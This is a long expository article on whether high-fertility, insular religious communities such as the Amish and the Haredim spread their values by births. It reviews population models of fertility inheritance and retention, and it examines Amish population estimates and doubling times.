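# High-fertility religious communities as a test of whether values that favour their own spread win out

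## The claim and the terms it needs

High-fertility religious communities are groups whose members have many more children than their neighbours and bring most of those children up to be members too. The two most discussed are the Amish, a Christian people of rural North America, and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, most of whom live in Israel and the United States. Both have grown for decades while birth rates around them fell. Writers with no particular interest in religion discuss them because their growth looks like a test of a general idea about values. If what people value affects how many children they have, and children mostly keep their parents' values, then the values that go with large families should become more common.

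The political scientist Eric Kaufmann (2010), in *Shall the religious inherit the Earth*, applied this idea to religion in general and argued that the devout would outgrow the secular. The Immanent Frame, a website on religion and public life, described Israel and its Haredim as the paradigm case for his argument. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a narrower claim on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He expects the future to favour groups with both high fertility and high insularity, the degree to which a community limits outside influence on its members.

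Both men are describing selection on values, in which a value becomes more common because its holders leave more successors who share it than other people do. This requires three conditions to hold at once.

- **Variation.** People differ in the value. If every couple wanted six children, there would be nothing to select among.
- **Transmission.** Successors tend to hold the value their predecessors held. If children took up values at random, large families would produce no more believers in large families than small ones do.
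- **Unequal growth.** Holders of the value leave more successors than other people.

The definition does not involve genes. In Nothing Human's *robin hanson on cultural evolution*, Hanson calls culture literally Darwinian because it consists of things that inherit from earlier things and vary in their fitness. Nobody has to intend for their values to spread, either. A couple may have eight children out of piety, without considering the size of later generations, and the effect on population is the same. Values unrelated to family size can also spread alongside those that affect it. If a community grows because it prizes children, its views on dress, prayer and television become more common too.

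### Parents and everyone else

Transmission is the condition most in doubt, because parents are only one source of what people come to value. Vertical transmission is the passing of values from parents to children: a girl grows up in a home where the family says grace before meals, and she says it in her own home later. Horizontal transmission is the passing of values between people who are not parent and child, such as peers, teachers and media. A young man from a family of nine takes a job in a city office where most colleagues have one child or none, and after some years two seems to him a sensible number. (Some specialists keep a separate word, "oblique", for what people learn from teachers and other unrelated elders.)

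A birth-rate advantage works only through the first channel. The extra children increase the number of people who hold a value only if they keep it themselves. If a group has twice as many children as it needs to replace itself, but half of them adopt the small-family outlook of their classmates, the group only replaces itself. The children who leave add to the number of people with the small-family outlook.

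Horizontal transmission can also work faster than a birth-rate advantage, since an adult can change her mind within a year while a birth-rate advantage takes a generation to show. A teacher or a television series also reaches far more people than a mother does. Horizontal transmission may favour small families as well. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviewed models in which people copy those with high status. In some of these, the high-status people reached or kept their positions by having fewer children, so people who copy them have smaller families too. In other models, people copy whatever is most common around them, which works against any minority that mixes freely.

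Slate Star Codex's *Cultural Evolution 2* (2015) described the outcome as a race between a minority's reproduction and the majority's power to assimilate it. The blog's readers had trouble finding historical cases in which a minority won by births alone; where one population did replace another, there had usually been an invasion as well. Readers' recollections are weak evidence, but they put some burden of proof on anyone who expects a minority to win by births alone this time. Researchers who study these communities use "assimilation" to mean that members' own behaviour or beliefs move towards those of the surrounding society, whether they leave or remain and attend every service.

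In *Cultural Rationality*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that people keep absorbing culture from elites, cities, firms and clubs long after their parents have raised them. Insularity therefore matters to his version of the claim, because a community has to limit those influences if its high birth rate is to spread its values.

How much this protects a community depends on why birth rates fall, which researchers have not settled. If people have small families because they copy others who do, then a community that limits outside contact also limits the copying. Colleran sets out a rival explanation, in which market economies reward long schooling, so parents put more into each child and have fewer of them. That pressure would affect a closed community too, unless it also kept some distance from the labour market. Colleran thinks that economic and cultural causes develop together, and that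 it is a mistake to give either priority in advance.

### The fall in birth rates

The standard measure of fertility is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she gave birth at each age at the rate recorded for that age in a given year. *Births*, the provisional federal count for 2025 (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026), gives US rates of 52.2 births per 1,000 women aged 20 to 24, 85.6 for those aged 25 to 29, 96.2 for those aged 30 to 34, and a rate for each of the other five-year age groups. A woman spends five years in each group, so adding up the rates and multiplying by five gives about 1,574 births per 1,000 women, or a total fertility rate of about 1.57.

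The rate combines the birth rates of women of different ages in a single year, so it can mislead when people change the timing of births. In 2025 American women in their late thirties had a higher birth rate than women in their early twenties, and some of today's childless 24-year-olds will have children later. Even so, 1.57 is far below replacement level, the fertility rate at which a generation just replaces itself, which is about 2.1 in rich countries. The 0.1 above two makes up for the slight surplus of boys among newborns and for girls who die before they can become mothers.

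The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The rate was almost 5 in 1950, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have fertility rates above or below the “replacement level”?* More than half of all countries are now below the replacement level of 2.1, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). Pew Research Center identifies Africa, at 4.0, as the only region still above it.

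In August 2026 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University argued that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility", in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They estimate a world rate of at most 2.19 children per woman for 2026, compared with the UN's 2.23, and put the global replacement level at about 2.20, which is higher than in rich countries because more children die young in poor ones. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that the two economists concede the gap is within measurement error. Their case that fertility is falling is stronger, since 37 countries recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected for them (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate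 for the first time*).

Fertility has recently fallen most in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, so neither poverty nor a lack of education is enough by itself to keep families large. The decline has also occurred in almost every culture. Colleran describes how, over two centuries, people of different religions, languages and economies converged on about two children or fewer. The Amish and the Haredim, who still average six or seven, are among the very few communities that have resisted this decline.

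### From births to members

A high birth rate makes a community grow only if enough of the children stay. The retention rate is the share of children raised in a community who belong to it as adults. The net growth factor is this rate multiplied by the number of daughters per woman. The community grows from within if this factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

In one invented community, women have six children on average, about three of them daughters. If 85% of children stay, the net growth factor is 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, so each generation is about two and a half times the size of the one before. With generations 27 years apart, the community grows roughly 3.5% a year and doubles every 20 years. It could lose almost two thirds of its children and still hold its size. A second invented community has 2.4 children per woman and 75% retention. Its fertility is above replacement level,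 but its net growth factor is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, so it is slowly dying out.

The calculation leaves out converts and childhood deaths, both of which are few among the Amish and the Haredim today. A more serious limit is that the claim is about values, while retention measures only membership. A daughter who stays in the church all her life but decides that three children are plenty counts as retained, even though she no longer values large families.

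Discussions of these communities often fail to distinguish growth in absolute numbers from growth in share of the population. A community's share also depends on what happens in the host society, the larger society in which the community lives, trades and, in some cases, votes and receives public support. Imagine a community of 1,000 people among 9,000 others, a 10% share. The table shows the result one generation later in three cases. In the first two, community women have two daughters each, the host society exactly replaces itself, and anyone who leaves the community joins the host society. In the third, nobody moves between the two, and the host society shrinks by a quarter, as the United States would at its present birth rate without immigration.

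| Case | Net growth factor | Community | Host society | Community's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children stay | 2.0 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 18.2% |
| 52% of children stay | 1.04 | 1,040 | 9,960 | 9.5% |
| Low births on both sides | 0.9 | 900 | 6,750 | 11.8% |

In the second case the community has grown but its share has fallen, while in the third it has shrunk but its share has risen. A rising headcount is therefore poor evidence that a community's values are becoming more common in society, and low birth rates elsewhere can raise a community's share even if the community doesn't grow. A group's influence can also differ from its share. When Hanson writes in *Cultural Rationality* that the descendants of the Amish and Haredim will "win", he means that they will become much more culturally influential than the heirs of today's dominant culture.

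### The Amish

The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, a sixteenth-century movement that held that baptism should be for adults who choose it. In 1693 Jakob Ammann, an elder in Switzerland and Alsace, led a breakaway over church discipline because he wanted members to avoid social contact with people the church had expelled. His followers began to settle in Pennsylvania in the early eighteenth century, and no Amish congregations remain in Europe. The largest settlements today are in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana, with others across many US states and in Canada. Most Amish speak a German dialect at home and English with outsiders.

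Amish belief centres on humility and on yielding to God and the community. A local congregation is typically a few dozen households who worship in one another's homes. Each congregation agrees on its own Ordnung, a body of mostly unwritten rules on dress, work and tools, and usually judges a new device by how it would affect the family and the congregation. Most congregations forbid members to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but members may ride in a neighbour's car, and many workshops run on diesel engines or compressed air.

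Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) that the state could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school longer. From about sixteen, young people enter Rumspringa, a period of courtship and looser supervision that ends when they ask for baptism or decide against it. Only baptised members can marry in the church, they must marry other members, and the church does not accept divorce. Those who leave before baptism have broken no vow and do not normally face shunning.

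Amish parents describe children as a gift from God, and many of their churches disapprove of contraception. They also give practical reasons. Children work alongside their parents on the farm or in the shop, and older people expect to live near their children and rely on family and church for care rather than on state pensions, which many Amish decline on principle.

### The Haredim

The word Haredi comes from a Hebrew term that the Book of Isaiah uses for those who tremble at the word of God. Some members dislike the label "ultra-Orthodox" because it suggests excess in what they see as simply Judaism. The movement took shape in nineteenth-century Europe, when rabbis resisted religious reform and the Jewish Enlightenment and insisted that halakha, Jewish law, governs every part of a Jew's life. The Holocaust destroyed most of its communities. Survivors rebuilt them in Jerusalem, Bnei Brak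 and Brooklyn, and on a smaller scale in cities such as London and Antwerp.

Haredim are diverse. Hasidic groups follow hereditary leaders called rebbes. "Lithuanian" Haredim look to the heads of the great yeshivas, or Talmudic academies, and Sephardi Haredim have roots in the Jewish communities of the Middle East and North Africa.

Haredim drive cars, use electricity outside the Sabbath and holy days, and make full use of modern medicine. They mainly restrict information. Many homes have no television, and many rabbis tell followers to use phones that block the open internet. Boys and girls attend separate schools. In much of the Israeli system, boys study few secular subjects after about thirteen and concentrate on the Talmud. Girls usually get more secular teaching. Many Israeli Haredi men continue full-time study after marriage while their wives earn much of the household's income. Couples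 tend to marry in their early twenties or sooner, after parents and matchmakers suggest a match and the two meet and agree.

Haredim explain their large families first by the commandment in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply, and by the belief that each child is a blessing. Rabbis permit contraception in some circumstances, and couples commonly ask for a ruling. Many families also have the Holocaust in mind. Parents name children after relatives who died in it, and describe having many children as a way of restoring what the Jewish people lost.

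## Population models: when a fertile minority grows and when it does not

The net growth factor describes a community on its own, leaving out what happens to the children who leave and whether the society they join is growing or shrinking. In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) present a small model that tracks both groups. They were replying to several authors, including Kaufmann, who had argued that high fertility must eventually take over because it passes from parents to children. Their subject was the world's population, but the model works just as well for one community and its neighbours.

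### The two-type model

The model counts only women, which avoids the question of who marries whom. Every woman is either high-fertility or low-fertility. High-fertility women have F daughters each on average, where F is above 1, so they more than replace themselves. Low-fertility women have f daughters each on average, where f is below 1. A high-fertility mother's daughter grows up to be high-fertility with probability p, and low-fertility otherwise. A low-fertility mother's daughter grows up to be low-fertility with probability q, and high-fertility otherwise.

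Multiplying daughters by probabilities gives what each woman contributes to the next generation.

| Contribution to the next generation | High-fertility mother | Low-fertility mother |
|---|---|---|
| High-fertility daughters | pF | (1 − q)f |
| Low-fertility daughters | (1 − p)F | qf |

These four entries form the transition matrix. Multiplying the current numbers of each type by the matrix gives the numbers in the next generation, and multiplying again gives those in the generation after that.

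Suppose first that nobody born to a low-fertility mother ever switches, so q is 1. High-fertility women then come only from high-fertility mothers, each of whom leaves pF of them, so after t generations their number is the starting number times (pF)^t. As before, pF is the net growth factor and must exceed 1 for the type to grow. If it is below 1, the high-fertility type shrinks, and the whole population shrinks with it because the low-fertility type cannot sustain itself either.

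Recruits from the other type make the requirement slightly easier to meet. Arenberg and colleagues prove that the population still declines whenever pF is below

[1 − Ff + f(F − 1)q] ÷ (1 − f)

This expression equals 1 when nobody switches from low to high, and drops below 1 when some do.

In their worked example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. The high-fertility way of life is fairly attractive. Of the daughters born into it, 80% stay, and 25% of the others join, so p is 0.80 and q is 0.75. pF is therefore 0.96, just under the threshold of about 0.975. Once the mix of types settles, the whole population multiplies by the same number every generation. That number is the larger eigenvalue of the matrix, which is the larger solution of λ² − 1.2075λ + 0.2178 = 0, or about 0.987.

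In the settled mix, 755 of every 1,000 women are high-fertility and 245 are low-fertility. The 755 have 906 daughters, of whom 725 stay high-fertility and 181 switch to the low-fertility type. The 245 have 81 daughters, of whom 61 stay low-fertility and 20 switch to the high-fertility type. The next generation therefore has 745 high-fertility women and 242 low-fertility women, or 987 in all.

A survey of this population would find a strong correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes. Daughters of high-fertility mothers have 1.03 daughters on average, almost twice the 0.55 for daughters of other mothers. Three quarters of all women belong to the type with above-replacement fertility, yet the population shrinks by 1.3% a generation. According to Arenberg and colleagues, the central error in the literature they criticise is to treat a mother-daughter correlation and the presence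 of a high-fertility group as enough to predict whether a population will grow.

The example is very close to the threshold for growth, though. If the high-fertility type kept 82% of its daughters instead of 80%, the population would grow. The model shows that growth is not guaranteed. Whether a group grows depends on its F and p.

### What the condition means for a community

Communities like the Amish and the Haredim are well above the threshold for growth. With five children per woman (2.5 per parent) and 85% retention, for instance, a community grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.85, or about 2.1, each generation. Growth would stop if retention fell to 40%, since 2.5 × 0.40 = 1, or if fertility fell to about 2.4 children per woman while retention stayed at 85%.

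Growth in numbers still leaves open how large a share of the population the members would become. The same model gives the answer if nobody joins the community and everyone who leaves takes up the outsiders' birth rate. Let R be the number of outsiders for each member. In the next generation, each present member leaves pF members and (1 − p)F leavers, and the R outsiders have fR daughters of their own. The mix stops changing when the new ratio of outsiders to members equals the old one:

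[fR + (1 − p)F] ÷ pF = R

Solving for R gives

R = (1 − p)F ÷ (pF − f)

With 2.5 daughters per member, 85% retention and 0.8 daughters per outsider, the population settles at about 0.28 outsiders per member (0.375 ÷ 1.325), so members make up 78% of the total. They never reach 100% because some of their children leave and join the outsiders in every generation. At that stage, about 62% of outsiders would have grown up in the community.

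Rearranging the formula gives a members' share of (pF − f) ÷ (F − f), which can never exceed the retention rate, p, however high the members' birth rate. Even if outsiders had no children, a community that kept 85% of its children would make up only 85% of the population. The table gives the lowest retention rate at which a community maintains its size, and the share it would eventually reach with 85% retention and outsiders having 0.8 daughters per woman.

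| Children per woman | Lowest retention that holds numbers steady | Final share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33% | 80% |
| 5 | 40% | 78% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 68% |
| 2.4 | 83% | 55% |

A community can keep a lasting share of the population even while it shrinks, as long as pF is above f. With five children per woman and 35% retention, a community would shrink by an eighth each generation. If outsiders shrank by a fifth each generation, not counting people who joined them from the community, the community's share would still settle at around 4%. At 32% retention or less, its share would fall towards zero.

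A community approaches its final share quickly by historical standards. One that starts at 1% of the population, with five children per woman and 85% retention, reaches 15% after three generations and about half after five, or roughly 135 years. But this requires every rate to stay constant throughout, and much of what the model leaves out affects whether the rates would do so.

The model also omits childhood deaths, which barely change F in rich countries, and marriage, which is harder to deal with. F is an average over all women, including those who never marry. Because the model leaves out men, it cannot show what happens if more sons than daughters leave a church whose members may marry only one another. Some women would then find no husband, and F would fall even though nobody wanted fewer children. Leavers may also continue to want larger families for a generation or two, which would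 raise the outsiders' birth rate and lower the members' final share.

Changes in fertility and retention over time matter most. Arenberg and colleagues point out that the high-fertility type still shrinks if pF stays below 1 from some date onwards, even if retention improves while births fall. They also worked through versions of the model in which the probabilities vary over time, depend on how common each type is, or apply to couples who have to find each other. In each of these examples the population declined, although the high-fertility type had above-replacement fertility throughout and kept more of its children than the other type did. Likewise, a growing community with a factor of 2.1 today may have a different factor in 2100.

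### Rowthorn's religiosity gene

In the two-type model, a daughter who leaves is lost to the community. In *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011), the Cambridge economist Robert Rowthorn considered what follows if she takes a genetic predisposition to religion with her. He assumed that culture alone decides how many children people have, and that religious people have more than secular people. He also assumed that carriers of a "religiosity" gene are more likely than average to become or remain religious.

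In Rowthorn's model, a child receives genes and a religious or secular upbringing from her parents. As an adult, she may switch from religious to secular or the reverse. *Models of Cultural Niche Construction with Selection and Assortative Mating*, a later paper that fits his model into a more general one, lists four switching probabilities, one for each combination of gene and upbringing, and notes his assumption that people marry only those who share their position on religion. Rowthorn worked out one version in which each person carries a single copy of the gene and another in which each parent contributes a copy.

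Leaving makes the religious group smaller than it would otherwise be, much as in the share formula above. But carriers who leave take the gene into the secular population. Their descendants are more likely than other secular people to become religious, and when they do, they have more children. Suppose, for illustration, that religious women have two daughters and secular women one, and that 60% of carriers are religious at any time, compared with 40% of everyone else. Carriers then average 1.6 daughters and non-carriers 1.4. If carriers start as a tenth of the population, they become the majority after about 17 generations. The gene becomes more common among both secular and religious people, and once everyone carries it, the religious share stops rising at 60%. Rowthorn calls this process "cultural hitch-hiking" because the gene doesn't raise fertility itself but spreads through its association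 with a practice that does.

How fast the gene spreads depends mainly on the gap in family size. Jason Collins, an economist who writes on evolution, summarises the results in a blog post, *Heritability of religion and fertility*. He reports large changes within five to ten generations if religious people have two or three times as many children as secular people. If they have only 1.3 times as many, a rare gene might need several hundred generations to become dominant. The gene spreads more slowly when people leave the religion, but even if half of those raised religious do so, it reaches most of the population within 20 generations.

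In *Model predicts 'religiosity gene' will dominate society* (2011), a news report on the paper, Rowthorn says that more people leave Christian churches in Europe and North America than convert to them. Amish births greatly outweigh the losses, but Catholics and Anglicans have too few children to replace those who leave and rely on immigration. In parts of East Asia, the mainstream churches grow by conversion, which the growth condition for a closed community assumes to be zero.

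The weakest part of the argument is the assumed gene for religiosity. Varsity's *Evolving towards God?*, an article in the Cambridge student newspaper, mentions studies that attribute about 40% of a person's inclination to believe in God to genes. Such a figure measures how much of the variation in belief within a population is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't identify any one gene or measure how much a gene would change the odds that a girl raised Amish stays Amish or that a secular man finds religion. Those odds are the model's inputs, so its timetables of 20 generations or several hundred depend on illustrative values. The fertility gap also has to last throughout, which means more than 500 years even for the 20-generation timetable.

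The model describes selection on a trait that makes some values easier to adopt, rather than on the values themselves. Citing research that links a genetic leaning towards religion with conservatism and obedience to authority, Rowthorn speculates that secular society might come to contain more people inclined that way. That may happen, but if an Amish leaver's secular great-grandson respects authority and has one child, he is not carrying on values that the Amish would recognise as their own.

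### Whether selection must end low fertility

A more general version of Rowthorn's argument does not depend on religion. If people from large families tend to have large families themselves, for whatever reason, they should make up a growing share of each generation until average fertility recovers. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2019) quantifies this effect.

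United Nations demographers assume that once a country's fertility has finished falling to a low level, it will fluctuate around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that animal breeders use. In this equation, the change in fertility from one generation to the next equals the heritability of family size multiplied by the difference between the size of family the average child comes from and the number of children the average woman has. The average child's family size is always the larger of the two unless all families are the same size. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women average two children, but the average family size across the four children is two and a half.

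Heritability here means the proportion of the differences between people that genes account for. Collins and Page set it at 0.3, the middle of a range of 0.2 to 0.4 from twin, adoption and family studies. As part of this evidence, the statistician Ronald Fisher found in 1930 that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had had. More recently, Danes with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of those born in 1968 and 1969 but had 15.1% of the children born to that group by the end of 1994. The group was only about 26 by then, so some of the difference may come from starting earlier rather than having more children in the end.

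With these settings, Europe's projected fertility rate at the end of the century is 2.46 children per woman, compared with 1.83 under the UN's method. North America's is 2.67, compared with 1.85. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and the chance that it stabilises this century drops below 5%.

Much of this follows from Collins and Page's assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard curve for counts of events. Under that distribution, the average child's family is exactly one child larger than the average woman's, whatever the average is. Multiplying that gap by a heritability of 0.3 makes fertility rise by 0.3 children every generation, or 0.05 every five years, in every low-fertility country and without limit. Arenberg and colleagues object that this contradicts the experience of developed countries over the past half century.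 They add that the model includes the number of children people want only as something passed down from parents, so it cannot explain how the children of large families came to have far smaller ones within a few generations.

Fertility data since 2019 do not support the projection. Collins and Page expected the world rate to reach 2.21 by 2095 to 2100, and the UN already put it at 2.25 for 2024. Their projected North American rate rises steadily from about 1.8, but the US rate was 1.57 in 2025. One decade cannot refute a claim about the long run, and Collins and Page had assumed no new shocks or ways of life that would lower fertility, while conceding that these were plausible. They answered that selection favours people who keep having children despite modern conditions. Once contraception is nearly perfect and women work almost as much as men, a new influence would have to differ from those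 that the growing part of the population had already withstood.

In the model in *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014), the outcome depends on whether new influences keep arriving. The model separates people's inclinations from how they actually live. Children inherit inclinations from their parents but pick up lifestyles from both parents and peers. In the first version, as Colleran describes it, 80% of people start with a latent preference for small families but have large ones as long as everyone around them does. Once a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads rapidly and the birth rate falls. The remaining 20% go on having large families and pass on their inclination, so their descendants eventually take over and fertility recovers.

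In the second version, people can have many preferences that affect family size, inheritance is less exact, and new lifestyles keep appearing. Someone whose ancestors resisted the first low-fertility lifestyle may find the fifth one appealing, so low fertility persists as long as new lifestyles keep coming. Kolk and colleagues therefore agree with Collins and Page that selection pushes fertility up, but they leave open whether it ever outweighs the effect of new lifestyles. Collins and Page suggest possible past examples of such novelties, including women's employment, higher incomes and better contraception, though researchers disagree about how much each contributed.

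Members of a community can encounter new lifestyles and reject them, as the high-fertility minority does in Kolk and colleagues' model, or they can limit their contact with them. Other models in Colleran's review are relevant to the second approach. In one by Kendal and colleagues, a preference for contraception can spread through a population even when selection strongly favours large families, provided that people learn a good deal from their peers and feel little pressure to conform. In another, by Fogarty and colleagues, a fertility decline that depends on spreading norms does not occur where learning from peers is restricted. In Borenstein and colleagues' model of linked subpopulations, a group in contact with low-fertility neighbours can shift to small families at a lower level of education than it would need in isolation. These results support Hanson's emphasis on insularity, but they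 are theoretical and do not measure how much contact an actual community can tolerate.

Arenberg and colleagues reject the inevitability claim on two grounds. First, the two-type model shows that low fertility can last without any new lifestyles if enough children of large families switch to the low-fertility type. Second, the high-fertility type can take over completely without the population growing. In the first version of Kolk and colleagues' model, the modeller chooses how many children that type has, and if this number falls below replacement, the population will still decline.

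Their evidence that it might fall comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a large programme of interviews with women in mostly poorer countries. They took 48 countries with nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births, and compared the number of children women had had by age 30. Between women born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s, the number fell in all but two countries. They then divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, rural or urban residence, whether they were Muslim, and whether they had any education. Fertility fell in every group, including those that started highest. Births by 30 could fall just because women were having children later, but the number of children women had by older ages also fell across the earlier cohorts.

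Their example of religious people in a rich country is the United States. Women who attended services regularly had more children than those who did not, but family size in both groups fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. The proportion of Americans who described themselves as religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Both F and p were therefore falling, contrary to the expectation that ordinary religiosity would spread through births.

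This is strong evidence against the idea that some large, loosely defined population must always remain fertile, but it bears much less on small communities with firm boundaries. South Indian rural Muslim women with some schooling are a statistical category. They have no common leaders who decide which telephones they may own, and nobody expels them for marrying the wrong person. Arenberg and colleagues accept that groups with high enough fertility and few enough leavers "may yet arise". The Amish and the Haredim are obvious candidates, but the paper gives no figures for either.

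### How strongly family size runs in families

All of these models need a measure of how closely the size of people's families matches that of their parents'. The usual measure is a correlation, which runs from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. According to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, the first estimates came from the British upper classes in the late nineteenth century. They ranged from 0.04, for 4,418 mixed pairs of mothers and daughters, to 0.21, for 1,000 pairs from titled families in which both marriages had lasted at least 15 years. Later estimates are similar, and *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* (Beaujouan and Solaz, 2019) gives 0.10 to 0.20 as the usual range across several countries. At a correlation of 0.15, the size of the family people grew up in accounts for about 2% of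 the variation in how many children they have.

Kolk and colleagues described the correlation between parents' and children's family sizes as growing over time, which would strengthen selection. Beaujouan and Solaz found the opposite in France, using a survey attached to the 2011 census with complete family histories for people born between 1922 and 1966, including 136,735 women. The correlation was about twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for those born in the 1960s. They had reasons to expect some weakening, because people now start families later, after more years away from their parents, and fewer French children grow up in the farming and practising Catholic households where large families were customary. Findings from other countries are mixed. Studies of Danish twins found that genes had come to matter more to fertility as people gained freedom over their own lives,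 while in Sweden the correlation hardly changed between people born in 1940 and those born in 1955.

In poorer countries the relation has reversed for a time. In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl (2020) combined 82 surveys from 40 developing countries, covering 966,498 women, and compared each woman's number of siblings with the number of children she had by age 25. Women with more siblings had more children in recent cohorts, but in earlier cohorts the link was weaker, and in many cases women from larger families had fewer children.

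Tom Vogl, an economist at the University of California San Diego, traces the reversal to education. Before birth rates fell, better-off parents had more children and gave them more schooling. When the fall began, people with more schooling were the first to have small families, so the daughters of the most fertile parents led the move to low fertility. A few decades later, less educated parents had the larger families. Their daughters also got less schooling, and women from large families again tended to have large families themselves. The ranking of families by fertility reversed within a single generation, which is hard to explain if a high birth rate is a fixed inheritance.

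Vogl also estimated how much selection raises average fertility. The effect equals the average number of extra children associated with each additional sibling a woman has, multiplied by the ratio of the variance to the mean of family size in her parents' generation. If each additional sibling goes with 0.1 more children, and the variance equals the mean, selection adds 0.1 children per woman. In countries where fertility had fallen below three children per woman, he estimated that selection raised it by about 4% on average, for example from 2.4 to 2.5.

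Vogl's formula has the same structure as Collins and Page's equation, but it uses the measured slope where they use 0.3. Ordinary correlations of 0.10 to 0.20 suggest a considerably weaker upward push on fertility than theirs. The push also might not last. In Vogl's two-group illustration, average fertility falls at first, rises for some generations, and then levels off as the groups' shares of the population stabilise.

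Arenberg and colleagues infer from Vogl's estimates that p is probably low for fertility in general. That is reasonable for whole countries, where most parents make no organised effort to hand on a family size. But the figure would be wrong for a community that keeps 85% of its children and in which those who stay have about as many children as their parents did. A small group with very strong transmission would barely affect a national correlation, which averages over millions of families. The limited data on schooling also suggest that transmission is stronger in some groups than in others. *Intergenerational fertility correlations in contemporary developing counties* found that daughters' family sizes matched their parents' more closely in rural areas than in urban ones, and among women with no education than among women with some. The Amish and the Haredim do educate their children, but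 largely in schools of their own.

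## Population counts for the Amish and the Haredim

The Amish and the Haredim are both growing fast, but their exact growth rates are hard to establish. The US census has no question about religion, and Israel's statistics office relies on surveys to identify Haredim. Researchers therefore estimate both populations, and their methods affect the estimated growth rates as well as the totals.

### How researchers count the Amish

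The most widely quoted Amish figures come from the Young Center for Anabaptist and Pietist Studies at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania. Its researchers count settlements (geographical communities) and the church districts (single congregations) in each one, rather than individual people. They draw on an annual almanac, settlement directories, regional newsletters, local informants and correspondents' letters to three periodicals with Amish readers, *Die Botschaft*, *The Budget* and *The Diary*.

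The estimate covers children as well as baptised adults. It includes every Amish group that travels by horse and buggy and excludes groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. A congregation that decided to allow cars would therefore no longer be counted, even if its members kept having large families.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts North America's Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. The college's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) gives a figure of 177,910 for 2000, and the usual estimate for 1900 is about 5,000. The Amish population is now more than 80 times as large as it was in 1900, but it is still only about 0.1% of the population of the United States and Canada.

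### Do the Amish double every 20 years?

Both profiles say that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years, which means it grows by about 3.5% a year. The Young Center's own totals and the estimate for 1900 give the following growth rates.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | 3.6% | 19 years |
| 2000–2017 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2017–2024 | 3.3% | 21 years |
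| 2024–2026 | 2.5% | 28 years |

The Amish population doubled about every 20 years in the twentieth century and the early part of this one. From 2017 to 2026, its growth rate implied a doubling time of about 22 years. If it had kept growing at the 20-year rate since 2017, it would now be about 435,000. The most recent growth is slower still, with a rise of 10,045 in the year to June 2025 and 10,245 in the year after.

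The doubling time makes a large difference to population size over a few decades. After forty more years of growth, the Amish would number about 1.7 million if their population doubled every 20 years, 1.5 million if it doubled every 22 years and 1.1 million if it doubled every 28 years.

The recent slowdown may not be real, because a small error in the totals could produce it. If growth had continued after 2024 at the average rate of the previous seven years, the 2026 total would have been about 428,000, less than 2% above the published estimate. Estimates of a population scattered over more than 700 settlements are unlikely to be that accurate.

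Growth in the number of districts has not slowed in the same way. Elizabethtown College counted 3,038 districts in 2024, 3,114 in 2025 and 3,285 in 2026, a rise of 2.5% in the first year and 5.5% in the second. The population estimate rose by 2.5% both times. The number of districts rose faster than the population estimate in the second year, probably in part because the Amish started 43 new settlements, compared with nine the year before, and a new settlement usually has only a few families. The average district shrank from about 132 people to 128. Had it stayed at 132, the 2026 population estimate would have been about 433,500. The estimate of the year's growth depends heavily on how many people the researchers assign to each new congregation.

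In *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish* (2015), Joseph Donnermeyer, a professor emeritus at Ohio State University, criticised the use of district counts as a stand-in for the number of people. Districts vary greatly in size, and splitting one in two does not double the number of people in it. The two halves may each take many years to reach the size of the original. Other writers had quoted doubling times of 20, 21 or 23 years, mostly without showing how they calculated them.

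He counted households instead. Each winter, many of *The Diary*'s local scribes report how many households their settlement has. For every settlement that reported in two consecutive years between 2009 and 2014, Donnermeyer compared the two numbers. This gave him 673 comparisons and an average doubling time of 20.5 years. The method assumes that the average household stays about the same size, which is reasonable over a year or two.

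His results for single years varied widely. Growth between 2010 and 2011 implied a doubling time of 24.9 years, and growth between 2011 and 2012 implied 18.0, so one slow year is weak evidence of a change in trend. Two slow years in a row are somewhat better evidence, and 28 years is outside the range he found, although he was measuring something different.

Donnermeyer also found large differences between settlements. Those with at least 100 households doubled in about 27 years, and those with fewer than 30 in about ten. Settlements founded before 1980 took almost 35 years to double, compared with eight for those founded after 2000. Much of the difference comes from migration, since families leave crowded old settlements to start new ones, so the growth rate of one famous settlement is a poor guide to that of the Amish as a whole. Elizabethtown College's *Growth of Amish Settlements and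 Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) shows the same pattern. The number of districts grew by a third in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Indiana, where almost 60% of the Amish live, and by 48% in the other states and Canada.

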